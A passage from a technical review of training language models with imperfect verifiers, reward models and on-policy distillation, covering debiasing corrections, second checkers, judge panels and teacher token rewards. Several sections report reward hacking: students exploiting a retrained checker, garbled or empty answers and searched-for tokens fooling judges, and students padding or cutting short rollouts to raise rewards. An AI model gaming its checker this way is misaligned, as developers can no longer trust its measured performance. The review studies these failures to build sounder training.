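The largest gain from the correction was from 52.52% to 59.21%. The same student reached 63.98% with the other reward model and no correction, so choosing a better reward model would have helped more. In programming, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong programs, the correction raised one student from 9.0% to 10.5% and the other from 8.6% to 8.7%.

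The sizes of these gains are uncertain because El Mansouri and colleagues trained each student only once per setting. One of their comparisons suggests how much such runs can vary. They trained Qwen3-0.6B with ordinary GRPO and the debiased reward but left the standard deviation uncorrected, which by their algebra should be equivalent to making no correction. With the 8-billion-parameter reward model, the student scored 72.8%, against 76.5% without any correction. This 3.7-point difference is larger than the gain from the full correction with GRPO (2.7 points with one reward model and 2.8 with the other). The researchers instead take the drop as evidence that both parts of the correction are necessary.

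One result with artificial errors also looks too good. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B from 59.8% to 71.0%, although the same student reached only 65.7% with perfect rewards. The researchers suggest that the correction also acts as regularization, which keeps the student from fitting its training data too closely. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain some of the gap.

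Still, the correction probably helps. The student trained with the correction did better in all 25 main comparisons (17 with artificial errors and 8 with real reward models), which would very rarely happen by chance.

A further test compared it with clipping, the usual limit on the size of updates. The student was Llama-3.2-1B, trained for 50 steps with artificial errors:

| J | Neither | Correction only | Standard clipping only | Both |
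|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 51.3% | 58.0% | 57.0% | 61.0% |
| 0.5 | 47.0% | 52.8% | 53.8% | 58.8% |
| 0.3 | 41.8% | 47.4% | 48.5% | 56.2% |

Clipping alone, which many developers already use, helped about as much as the correction alone, and using both helped most. With a much tighter limit on each update, the correction raised the score by a point or less, and slightly lowered it at a J of 0.3. That would make sense if the correction works mainly by letting the student change faster.

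### Estimating the error rates

El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the GSM8K training problems, about 1,494, to estimate each judge's error rates. They altered numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong, then measured how often the judge accepted the altered answers and how often it rejected the unaltered ones.

They also derive how many solutions are enough. To estimate J to within a fraction $\delta$ of its true value, with a probability of at most $\eta$ of missing that target, it is enough to have

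$$m = \frac{2}{\delta^2 J^2}\,\ln\frac{4}{\eta}$$

solutions of each kind. A J of 0.46, a tolerance of 10% and a confidence of 95% call for about 4,100 correct and 4,100 wrong solutions. If J is only 0.1, the requirement rises to about 88,000 of each, so the judges most in need of correction are the hardest to measure. With their 747 of each kind, the formula guarantees an error of no more than 23.5% for the first reward model and 18.4% for AceMath.

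The guarantee is conservative. By the usual margin of error for a survey, 747 solutions of each kind would be enough to estimate the first model's J to within about 10%. Because the correction only multiplies the advantages, a 10% error in J makes them about 10% too large or too small, which hardly matters.

A calibration set that does not resemble the student's work is a bigger problem, and adding more solutions of the same sort will not fix it. Changing a number in a correct solution often creates an obvious contradiction, but a student's own mistake may be carried consistently through the rest of its argument. This may be why AceMath was the less useful judge in training despite its higher measured J.

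A more reliable approach would be to sample the student's own solutions, check them against trusted answers, and repeat this during training. A J measured only at the start can soon go out of date, as it would have for the judges in the school mathematics experiments described earlier.

### A correction that needs only one rate

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, compare two corrections. Their backward correction is the debiased reward described above. It becomes unstable when J is small, because the rewards for accepted and rejected rollouts differ by 1/J. When J is 0.1, the difference is 10, and a single wrong verdict can dominate an update.

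Their forward correction instead reweights each rollout's contribution so that the average update points in the right direction, without trying to recover its full size. It needs only the false negative rate. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, where each rollout's update is proportional to its weight, one can give accepted rollouts a weight of $N$ and rejected ones a weight of $-(1-N)$. With the rates used earlier, these are +0.324 and −0.676, and the averages are

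$$\text{correct: } 0.676 \times 0.324 - 0.324 \times 0.676 = 0$$

$$\text{wrong: } 0.216 \times 0.324 - 0.784 \times 0.676 = -0.46$$

Training makes wrong solutions less likely, so correct ones become more likely. The false positive rate changes only the size of this effect. Accepted and rejected rollouts always differ by exactly 1, however poor the judge is. Cai and colleagues report that this version learned faster and stayed stable under heavier noise.

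The false negative rate is also easier to estimate during training when the checker is a program that compares answers, because nearly all of its mistakes are rejections of correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues had a small language model recheck about 10% of the rejected answers. Suppose the program accepts 300 of 1,000 rollouts, and the model accepts 7 of the 70 rejected answers it rechecks. Then about 70 of the 700 rejected answers were correct, and the false negative rate is about 70/370, or 19%.

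When the errors depended on the format of the answer, the student scored 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without any correction. With real checkers, Gupta and Joshi report gains of only 1.2 to 2.8 points over an uncorrected program. They add that Cai and colleagues apply both corrections after GRPO's normalization, which would otherwise cancel them.

### When the errors depend on the problem

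Both corrections assume that the judge's errors are random, so that the same rates apply to every problem. A wrong answer key breaks this assumption. Gupta and Joshi note that the forward correction failed even with the true error rates in Zhu and Kang's experiments, where the answer keys were the student's own mistakes.

If the key for the babysitting problem gives the wrong answer of $6, the checker accepts the three $6 solutions, half of the wrong ones, and rejects both correct ones. With the forward weights above, the $6 solutions get +0.324 and the correct ones get −0.676. The debiased reward gives them 1.70 and −0.47. Either way, training pushes the student towards $6. If the teacher's keys are right on most problems, the overall J is positive, and the backward correction strengthens the push on every problem, including those with wrong keys.

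Using separate error rates for each problem would teach the student to avoid $6 instead of favoring it. On this problem the checker rejects every correct solution and accepts half of the wrong ones, so J is −0.5, and the debiased reward becomes −1 for an accepted rollout and +1 for a rejected one. But the two $600 solutions and the unfinished one would get the same +1 as the correct ones. The developer would also have to know a problem's answer to know its error rates, and could then correct the key directly. Gupta and Joshi found that rechecking the labels was the only remedy that worked against wrong keys of this kind. Neither correction has been tried on errors that a student can learn to exploit.

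### Giving rejected answers a second look

A developer can also let a second model overturn verdicts directly, instead of using it to estimate an error rate. *TinyV*, whose audit of rejected answers appears earlier, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to do this. During the student's training, a program compares each answer with the key, and the model checks only the answers the program rejects.

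The checker learned from 159,000 examples, half of them correct answers. Two larger language models had labeled the examples, and when people checked 200 answers that both had labeled correct, only one was wrong. The checker itself was smaller than the 7-billion-parameter students it rewarded.

On a set of hard problems, the program wrongly rejected about 20% of rollouts on average. Early in training, it found no correct rollout for half of the problems, whereas the larger models found none for only 35%. So for 15% of the problems, the student had found a correct solution at least once but learned nothing from it.

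| Student and checker | Hard-to-check answers | MATH | AMC | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, program only | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | 68.7% | 73.4% | 43.4% | 32.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, program only | 62.7% | 79.8% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV | 69.1% | 80.8% | 53.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |

The average gains of 2.6 and 2.8 points come mostly from one test, which the researchers built from problems whose answers are hard to compare. Without that test, the first student's average gain was 0.2 points and the second's was 1.6. The researchers also trained on problems where they knew the program made mistakes, so training on an ordinary set of problems would probably bring a smaller benefit. But the second look added only 6% to the cost of training.

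Developers often leave such problems out and use only ones with simple numerical answers, but that worked less well here. The first student averaged 49.2% after training on 5,000 easily checked problems, 2.6 points less than after training on the harder problems with the program's flawed verdicts.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested a similar arrangement with an ordinary reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, as the second checker. Adding this checker raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average score on six mathematics tests from 55.0% to 57.3% and made training take 25.7% longer. On general science questions, where the program marked only 47% of correct answers as correct, the gain was 3.6 points.

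The program also missed more correct answers when they came from stronger models, which tend to solve more of the problems whose answers are complicated. A second check may therefore become more useful as the student improves.

### Why the second checker must rarely accept wrong answers

Rechecking only the answers the program rejected recovers some correct ones, but it wrongly accepts some others and cannot remove the program's false positives.

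Cai and colleagues tested a program and a model judge on MATH-500, with J values of 0.90 and 0.50, and the program works better alone than combined with the judge. If their errors were independent, letting the judge reconsider every solution the program rejected would cut false negatives from 10.4% to 1.7% but raise false positives from zero to 33.6%, lowering J to 0.65. For J to improve, the judge would need to accept fewer than 9% of wrong solutions. Requiring both to accept would keep false positives at zero but reject a quarter of correct solutions, lowering J to 0.75.

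A second checker can weaken training on hard problems even if it raises J, the share of correct solutions accepted minus the share of wrong ones accepted. Suppose a program rejects 10% of correct solutions and accepts no wrong ones. A model then rechecks the rejected solutions, accepting 80% of the correct ones and 5% of the wrong ones. J rises from 0.90 to 0.93. If 50 of the student's 1,000 solutions to hard problems are correct, the program accepts 45 of them. The model recovers 4 more but also accepts about 48 wrong ones.

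The extra false positives also raise the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, from 0.21 to 0.30. Under GRPO, this narrows the gap between the advantages of correct and wrong rollouts (J/σ) from 4.3 to 3.1. For a student that solves 80% of problems, the same model would widen the gap from 2.0 to 2.3. A developer could therefore use the second checker on easier problems and only the program on the hardest ones, although none of these studies tested that.

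### Why a more accurate checker can be a worse reward

Huang and colleagues also trained their second checker on examples of right and wrong verdicts. It became more accurate at reconsidering rejected answers, but the student learned less from it:

| Second checker | Share of its acceptances that were correct | Share of correct answers it accepted | Student's best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.0% |
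| Original model | 68% | 49% | 57.3% |
| After extra training | 73% | 62% | 55.6% |

The student had learned to exploit the retrained checker. Gupta and Joshi report that the training reward began to rise away from GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers near step 450. The 55.6% is the student's best score during the run, so it does not reflect the later damage.

Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor measure of this risk, because the set contains only the kinds of mistakes that models make before anyone rewards them for fooling the checker. Huang and colleagues therefore tested checkers on deliberately bad answers, such as empty characters and garbled text. These answers fooled checkers that write out their reasoning, with or without extra training, in up to 77.9% of cases. Checkers that give a verdict directly resisted them much better, and when one of these supplied the reward, the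 student did not exploit it. This may be because text in an answer can derail a checker's written reasoning, and checkers that give a direct verdict don't write any.

A more accurate checker may also help little if the current one is already good. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify, a model trained to compare answers, was far more accurate than a standard program, but using it instead of the program as the reward raised the student's score by only 0.8 points. If the program's J is already 0.90, removing its remaining errors would strengthen Dr. GRPO's updates by only 11%.

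Some designs limit what the student can gain by fooling a model. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which a model that scores individual steps supplies rewards only when every rollout in the group has failed the answer check. When the same kind of model supplied all the rewards, a student's GSM8K accuracy fell from 71% to 31%. The restricted design avoided this collapse. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, likewise found that combining a reward model with an answer check kept the check's stability while adding finer distinctions between answers.

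Developers can also retrain a judge on the tricks that fool it. In one study reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, researchers searched for tokens that made a judge accept wrong answers, then trained the judge to reject them. Over ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and none of the collapses seen with the original judge recurred. But the underlying weakness remained, because a new search found other tokens that made the retrained judges accept 9 to 31% of wrong answers.

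### Panels of judges

Several judges voting should be more reliable than one, if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from or contradicts the other. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

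The number of independent judges that a panel is worth depends on how strongly the judges' errors are correlated:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\phi}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\phi$ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. On the main dataset $\phi$ was 0.391, so nine judges provided 9/4.13, or 2.18, effective votes. The first five provided 1.96 of these. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would provide only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

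| Dataset | Majority vote of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% on the first dataset. Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining votes, such as giving more weight to accurate judges. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. Gupta and Joshi mention another method, designed for correlated judges, that beat majority voting on most benchmarks. Nobody has tested either approach in reinforcement learning.

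Adding a second judge helps less when the two judges' errors are correlated. Suppose each judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones, and a solution earns the reward only if both accept it. If their errors were independent, J (the share of correct solutions accepted minus the share of wrong ones accepted) would rise from 0.70 to 0.77. With a correlation of 0.391, both judges would accept about 10% of wrong solutions instead of 4%, and J would be 0.74. The second judge would double the amount of checking but provide only a little over half the gain expected with independent errors.

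These figures may not carry over exactly to mathematics. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Judges might also share fewer errors in mathematics, because there are more ways to be wrong. But they could share more errors on a student's solutions, because training rewards the mistakes that judges miss, and wrong answers that fool one judge often fool others.

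A developer can still use disagreement within a panel to choose which verdicts to have people check. On the main dataset, all nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. On the other 681 items, about 37% of the majority verdicts were wrong, compared with 28% across all 1,000. Checking only the items on which the judges disagreed would therefore find about a third more errors per check than checking items chosen at random.

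### Spending on trusted labels

El Mansouri and colleagues used 1,494 labeled problems for calibration, in effect to calculate a single number by which to multiply the rewards. The same labels might be more useful for correcting particular verdicts.

The choice of which problems to label matters a great deal. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that used the student's own most common answer as the answer key, a method that tends to collapse as the student grows more confident in its mistakes. Adding correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented the collapse when the researchers chose problems where labels were most needed, but not when they chose at random. If a teacher gets 20 of 100 keys wrong, checking 20 at random would find only about four of the mistakes.

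A small audit can show where rewards are likely to be wrong. In a study of faulty programming tests that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers examined 16 sample programs per task to predict which tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the undeserved rewards.

Formal proofs can supply trusted evidence without human labels. The system mentioned earlier, which translates answers into formal statements, sometimes accepts wrong answers. But one student model trained with this system checking its most common answer averaged 35.40 on nine tests, almost as high as the 35.56 it averaged when trained with an answer key.

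Even unreliable evidence can help if it does not decide the outcome alone. In another experiment with the student's own votes, a checker that ran code was right about only 25 to 39% of the answers it approved. Giving those answers extra weight in the vote improved on ordinary voting in all 15 combinations of model and test. Discarding every answer the checker did not approve made the results worse.

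Trusted verdicts are less effective against errors that the student has already learned to exploit. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, when a perfect checker replaced the faulty one at every tenth training step, learning that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required a perfect checker at every second step, and even then the student kept producing the words that had earned it undeserved rewards.

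## A teacher's token probabilities as a reward

On-policy distillation moves the student's probabilities for the tokens in its own rollout towards the teacher's probabilities for those tokens. Unlike training on verdicts, it does not require judging whether a solution is correct.

### From a divergence to a token reward

The method minimizes the KL divergence between the two models. This measure gives different results depending on which model's text it averages over. On-policy distillation normally uses the reverse KL divergence, which averages over solutions $y$ that the student writes:

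$$D = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{student}}\left[\log p_{\text{student}}(y) - \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y)\right]$$

A model's probability for a whole solution is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token. Reversing the sign of each term gives the token reward:

$$r_t = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid \text{prefix}) - \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid \text{prefix})$$

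The average total of these rewards over the student's rollouts is $-D$. A reinforcement learning algorithm that raises the total therefore lowers the divergence.

Suppose the student in the babysitting example has written "50 minutes is" and continues with "half an hour":

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Token reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| half | 0.60 | 0.02 | −3.40 |
| an | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
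| hour | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.01 |

Nearly all of the penalty falls on "half", where the mistake happened. If the student had instead written "5/6" (treated here as one token), to which it gave a probability of 0.25 and the teacher gave 0.93, the reward would have been +1.31.

Zhang points out that a negative token reward makes one token, such as "half", less likely without specifying a replacement. The lost probability goes mostly to other tokens that the student was already likely to write, which may not include "5/6". Some versions of the method therefore compare the teacher's and student's probabilities for many possible tokens at each position.

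An exact update for each token would also count the rewards of all later tokens, because an early choice affects what follows. Most implementations count only the token's own reward. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, show that this shortcut biases the updates but makes them much less noisy. Their worst-case variance grows with the square of the rollout's length, compared with the fourth power for exact updates.

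This form of the method became popular through *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 blog post by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The post credits DAgger, the imitation learning method mentioned earlier, along with Alibaba's Qwen3 and two methods for language models, GKD and MiniLLM. It mostly showed how simple the method can be and how little compute it can take. Software for reinforcement learning often already includes a KL penalty, and replacing the starting model with the teacher in that penalty takes about one line of code. The teacher only processes the rollout, which takes much less compute than generating one.

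The post reproduces a table from the Qwen3 report about a student that initially scored 55.0% on the AIME 2024 competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. In its own experiment, Thinking Machines Lab raised an 8-billion-parameter student's score from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. It used another 8-billion-parameter model as the teacher because that worked slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter one.

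### What the reward measures

The token reward measures how closely the student's text matches what the teacher would write. Any information it contains about the right answer comes from the teacher's probabilities.

In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student model treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher, which could solve the problem, gave low probabilities to the tokens that began the faulty lines of reasoning. The wrong final answer received no penalty because it was predictable from the preceding text. This is sensible if the earlier penalties correct the reasoning, but it means a token's reward can be close to zero whether the token is right or wrong.

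In *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers*, He and Li (2026) tested whether the reward favors steps that help the student. They took 30,000 steps from mathematics solutions by the student, Qwen3-1.7B, and used a 4-billion-parameter model as the teacher. For each step, they had the student finish the solution 128 times from each of three points: before the step, after it, and after a replacement step from the teacher. They measured how much each step helped by the difference in success rates.

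The correlation between a step's token rewards and its usefulness was weak, at about +0.11 in rollouts that ended with a wrong answer and −0.09 in those that ended with a correct one. In the correct rollouts, less useful steps therefore tended to get very slightly higher rewards.

The teacher's replacement steps still raised the student's chance of success, by 6.4 percentage points in failed rollouts and 0.7 in successful ones. The student's own steps raised it by 3.2 points in successful rollouts and lowered it by 2.1 in failed ones, and He and Li conclude that the student's steps are better when it succeeds. But that comparison favors the student, because successful rollouts are the ones in which it happened to choose good steps. Over all rollouts, the average effect of its own steps must be zero, since its chance of success before a step already averages over the steps it might take, whereas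 the teacher's steps helped in both groups. However, the token rewards for the student's step barely reflected how much a replacement would help.

### When the strongest teacher taught worst

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, propose a measure called informativeness to assess whether a teacher's rewards point towards correct solutions. They average the token rewards within each rollout, then compare correct rollouts with wrong ones:

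$$I = \text{mean token reward on correct rollouts} - \text{mean token reward on wrong rollouts}$$

If correct rollouts average −0.20 per token and wrong ones −0.35, $I$ is +0.15. A negative $I$ means the student's wrong rollouts resemble the teacher's writing more than the student's correct rollouts do.

The researchers used four teachers to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a student previously trained only on general text prediction. Extra training with GRPO had made two of the teachers better at mathematics.

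| Teacher, strongest first | Informativeness | Student's progress |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-GRPO | Stayed negative | Fell early, then stayed near 2% on AIME 2025 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-GRPO | Began negative, rose above zero | Improved late and finished best |
| Qwen3-4B | Near zero | Improved quickly, then stopped |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Near zero | Improved quickly, then stopped |

The student trained with the strongest teacher performed worst. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the text to which the teacher assigns high probability and the text the student writes. They conclude that a teacher's informativeness matters more than its ability.

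Their final benchmark results show a much smaller failure. A student of the same strongest teacher, trained with the same limit on token rewards as in the comparison above, scored 13.5% on AIME 2025 instead of the 2% in that comparison. It averaged 28.1% over seven tests, against 28.6% for a student of the smaller GRPO teacher. The two sets of runs must have differed in some way, so the size of the strongest teacher's failure is uncertain.

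Informativeness ($I$) can be positive even if the teacher cannot tell correct rollouts from wrong ones on any particular problem. This can happen because correct rollouts come mostly from easy problems, on which both models may be confident and the token rewards close to zero. Comparing correct and wrong rollouts for the same problem would be safer.

A second study casts doubt on informativeness as the explanation. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model from DeepSeek, with two teachers. Training with JustRL-1.5B, the same model after further reinforcement learning, closed more than 80% of the gap between student and teacher. Training with R1-Distill-7B, a slightly stronger teacher, produced no improvement.

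Yet the two teachers' rewards were about equally informative. When a correct and a wrong rollout were picked at random, the correct one had the higher mean token reward 73% of the time with the successful teacher and 75% with the failed one. Li and colleagues suggest that the larger teacher's token rewards partly cancelled each other out, but they did not test this.

They also suggest that the larger teacher had nothing new to teach. R1-Distill-7B and the student came from the same training process, so the teacher may just have fitted the same data better. To test this, they made JustRL-1.5B the student. It lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning when its teacher was its own earlier checkpoint, and it fell to about the same level when its teacher was R1-Distill-7B, even though R1-Distill-7B had scored slightly higher than the student. A student can therefore get worse by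 learning from a better model, because training copies the way the teacher writes rather than its score.

A teacher also seems easier to learn from when its habits are similar to the student's. In another comparison by Li and colleagues, two 4-billion-parameter teachers had broadly similar scores, but one was trained with GRPO directly after pretraining. The student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, learned better from that teacher, and more of their most likely tokens matched from the start. This may explain why a GRPO teacher worked well here but badly for Wang and colleagues, whose teacher had gone through Qwen's full post-training before GRPO.

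The ranking of teachers also changed when Wang and colleagues used a student that had already been through post-training. Across four mathematics competitions, this student averaged 34.4% with the stronger teacher and 33.4% with the weaker one. They call the difference decisive, but it is only one point, even though the stronger teacher's own average was about 20 points higher than the weaker teacher's (54.0% against 33.4%).

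### Rewards gained through length

A student can earn higher token rewards while its answers get worse. Wang and colleagues saw this happen in two ways, both involving rollout length. Thinking Machines Lab, by contrast, describes the reverse KL divergence as "unhackable", because a low divergence always means that the teacher assigns a high probability to the student's behavior.

The first was padding. Suppose 200 tokens of faulty reasoning receive a total reward of −100, an average of −0.5 per token. If the student adds 1,800 filler tokens with rewards near zero, the average rises to −0.05, although the reasoning is no better. When Qwen3-4B-GRPO taught Qwen3-1.7B, the rollouts grew until they reached the length limit, and many ended without an answer.

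The second was stopping early. A student can earn good token rewards for a safe opening such as "We are given the problem", then end the rollout before the reasoning, where mistakes would lower its average reward. With Qwen3-1.7B-GRPO as the teacher and the untrained base model as the student, rollouts became extremely short late in training. In both cases the average reward rose while accuracy fell.

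These averages describe the result but don't fully explain it. When each token's update depends only on its own reward, the student is not rewarded for diluting an earlier penalty with filler. It learns to add filler only if the filler tokens are themselves rewarded, or at least penalized less than the alternatives, and it learns to stop too soon only if the token that ends a solution is rewarded when it comes early. Fu and colleagues observed part of this. In the runs they examined, most tokens received negative rewards, which made training sensitive to the few positive ones, often common filler words and short continuations.

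A student may also keep reasoning too long because the teacher gives stopping almost no probability. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) describes students with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters that learned from Qwen3-8B to reason at length before answering. Within the first ten training steps, the share of rollouts in which the student finished its reasoning fell from 62% to 21% for the largest student and from 58% to 11% for the smallest. In a typical rollout that ran to the length limit, the teacher's probability of ending the reasoning never exceeded about one in ten million.

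The teacher did favor stopping where the student had already chosen to stop, typically giving it a probability of 0.98 for the largest student and 0.67 for the smallest. Training mostly preserved the stops that came with a right answer and removed the others. Before training, 52% of the largest student's stops came with a right answer, compared with only 4% of the smallest student's, so the smallest student had almost no stops left after training. Students that answered without a separate reasoning phase did not have this problem.

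### Clipping and compressing the rewards

Token rewards have no lower limit. If the teacher gives a token a probability of one in a million and the student gives it 0.5, the reward is −13.1, which can outweigh hundreds of ordinary tokens. Wang and colleagues tried two ways of reducing such extremes. Clipping replaces any reward beyond a fixed limit with the limit itself. Compression shrinks large rewards but keeps their order:

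$$\tilde r_t = \text{sign}(r_t)\,\log(1 + |r_t|)$$

Clipping to ±1 turns both the −3.40 for "half" and the −13.1 into −1, while compression turns them into −1.48 and −2.65. Small rewards hardly change under either method.

The student is again Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which averaged 4.5% over the seven tests before training. Training it with GRPO and an answer key, without a teacher, raised the average to 22.4%.

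| Teacher | Teacher's own average | Ordinary token rewards | Clipping | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-GRPO | 50.2% | 28.1% | 28.6% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-GRPO | 65.4% | 26.7% | 28.1% | 26.8% |

All six distilled students outperformed the one trained with GRPO. The remedies added between 0.1 and 2.3 points. With the smaller teacher, compression improved all seven scores, while clipping improved four and lowered three. With the larger teacher, clipping worked better than compression. Wang and colleagues suggest that a distant teacher's extreme rewards contain more noise, which clipping removes and compression keeps. This is plausible, but differences of one or two points on these tests are weak evidence for it.

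Training curves support the remedies more clearly, since clipping produced shorter rollouts and higher accuracy with the larger teacher. But clipping does not always control length, because it only limits the size of a bad signal and cannot supply one that is missing. The students in *Solving Without Stopping* no longer finished their reasoning even though the researchers had clipped every token reward to ±1.

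### Whether the student can learn something new

Wang and colleagues argue that on-policy distillation helps a student find solutions faster but does not expand what it can solve. They counted a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts was right. Distilled students did clearly better than the original model with up to about 64 attempts, but the original model caught up as the number of attempts rose to 1,024.

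Solving a problem once in 1,024 attempts doesn't necessarily show that a model can reason its way to the answer. Answers in AIME, one of the competitions the researchers use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

*Solving Without Stopping* supports the same conclusion with 32 or 48 attempts per problem. In all 27 combinations of student, training method and test, the distilled student's accuracy on a single attempt stayed below the share of problems the original student could solve in many attempts. A method could teach new skills and still fall short of that share, so a more direct test is to compare the share solved in many attempts before and after training. Averaged over the three tests, it usually changed by about 10 percentage points or less. One exception was the 4-billion-parameter student on AIME 2026, where the share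 rose from 40% to 70% (12 problems to 21).

Some of the improvement may not come from the teacher's knowledge. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) reports training students only on rollouts with noisy token rewards, only on rollouts without them, or on both. All three groups improved at similar rates and ended at similar levels. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) reports that that study's researchers could also match distillation's gains without a teacher, by making the student's least likely tokens even less likely. A student that becomes more consistent in this way would do better when given few attempts but not when given many.

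The best evidence that students can learn something new comes from Tang and Yang's own experiments, which controlled what each model knew. They invented 25 arithmetic-like operations, each defined by a table of random digits that a model could only memorize. The students learned 20 of the tables and practiced applying them in a chain, with each result feeding into the next step. They did not learn to work out two branches separately and combine the results, as in $(a \circ b) \circ (c \circ d)$. The teachers were copies of the student with extra training, so they were no larger.

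Students learned to handle branches if their teacher could. Across four models, they solved an average of 79.1% of problems with arrangements of branches they had never seen, compared with 0.7% for students whose teacher lacked the skill. With 32 attempts, they solved 88.1%. Students were much less successful at learning facts. When a teacher had memorized the other five tables, its students answered only 13.1% of single questions about them correctly.

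The difference comes from the reverse KL divergence, which rewards the student only for tokens it writes. The student almost never writes a digit it has no basis for predicting. Tang and Yang then used the forward KL divergence, which averages over the tokens the teacher would write and so penalizes the student for giving them low probability. With training still on the students' own rollouts, one student's accuracy on the new facts rose from 11% to 54% and another's from 33% to 94%.

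The same pattern appeared with real questions. When a teacher scored 85% on questions about facts from 2026, its student scored 10% after training, slightly below its starting score. On competition mathematics, a teacher that scored 44% raised its student's score from 17% to 24%. Tang and Yang also cite the Qwen3 report, in which on-policy distillation increased the share of mathematics problems a student could solve within 64 attempts, while reinforcement learning did not.

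These results are easier to reconcile if the limit applies to single tokens and not to whole solutions. Suppose a solution depends on ten choices, and the student makes each one correctly 20% of the time. It would find the full solution about once in ten million attempts, so in 1,024 attempts it would almost certainly earn no reward for a correct answer. Token rewards can improve each choice separately. The student could then learn to combine steps it already takes occasionally, but not to take a step it never takes. None of the studies tested this directly.

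### When the student's prefix goes wrong

The teacher's probability for a token depends on the prefix, which the student wrote. Once the prefix contains an error or text that the teacher would not have written, the teacher's probabilities may no longer be a useful guide, which this report calls prefix failure. In the babysitting example, "an" and "hour" had rewards near zero because they naturally continued a mistake.

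Repetition is the clearest case. Fu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter student with a teacher of the same size that had learned from long reasoning examples. Some of the student's rollouts repeated the same text over and over. Language models tend to continue established patterns, so the teacher also gave the repeated tokens high probabilities. As a result, the repetition drew almost no penalty even though it ruined the solution.

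The same study found a more mundane problem that arises when two models split the same text into different tokens. The student wrote the marker that opens its reasoning as three tokens, but the teacher would have split it in different places. The teacher therefore gave the first token a low probability, even though it would have written the same marker.

Fu and colleagues tested two fixes. The first ignored the rewards for such markers. The second compared the models' probabilities for all of the teacher's most likely tokens at each position, not only for the token the student wrote.

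| Training method | Average over five mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None (original student) | 28.2% |
| Ordinary token rewards | 36.4% |
| Ignoring problem markers | 40.7% |
| Comparing the teacher's likeliest tokens | 41.7% |
| Both | 41.5% |

Most of the 4.3-point gain from ignoring the markers came from AIME 2024, where the student solved eight problems instead of three. The benefit of comparing more tokens is also uncertain, because Li and colleagues found that scoring only the student's token worked about as well in their experiments.

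The teacher's guidance may also weaken as a rollout gets longer. Li and colleagues selected student rollouts of more than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at different points and had the teacher finish them. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's. After 16,000, it was 2 points higher. The very long rollouts probably included many that had gone badly wrong, so the decline may be smaller in ordinary ones. In training, rollout limits of 3,000 or 7,000 tokens worked best. With limits of 10,000 or more, training became unstable in its later stages, and in the longest runs the instability began at the ends of rollouts and spread towards the beginning.

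If errors in the prefix spoil the teacher's guidance, training should work worst on hard problems. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) selected 904 problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved at most 75% of the time and used Qwen3-4B as the teacher. The divergence between the models fell throughout training, as intended, but the student's accuracy on AIME 2024 also fell, by 7 to 13 points in the five main comparisons.

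This is a clear reason not to judge progress by the divergence, but the evidence that accuracy fell is weaker than it looks. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the untrained student's score varied between 40.0% and 46.7% across repeated tests. Repeating one training run with different random seeds gave changes of −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points. On AIME 2025, two of the trained students scored slightly higher than the untrained one.

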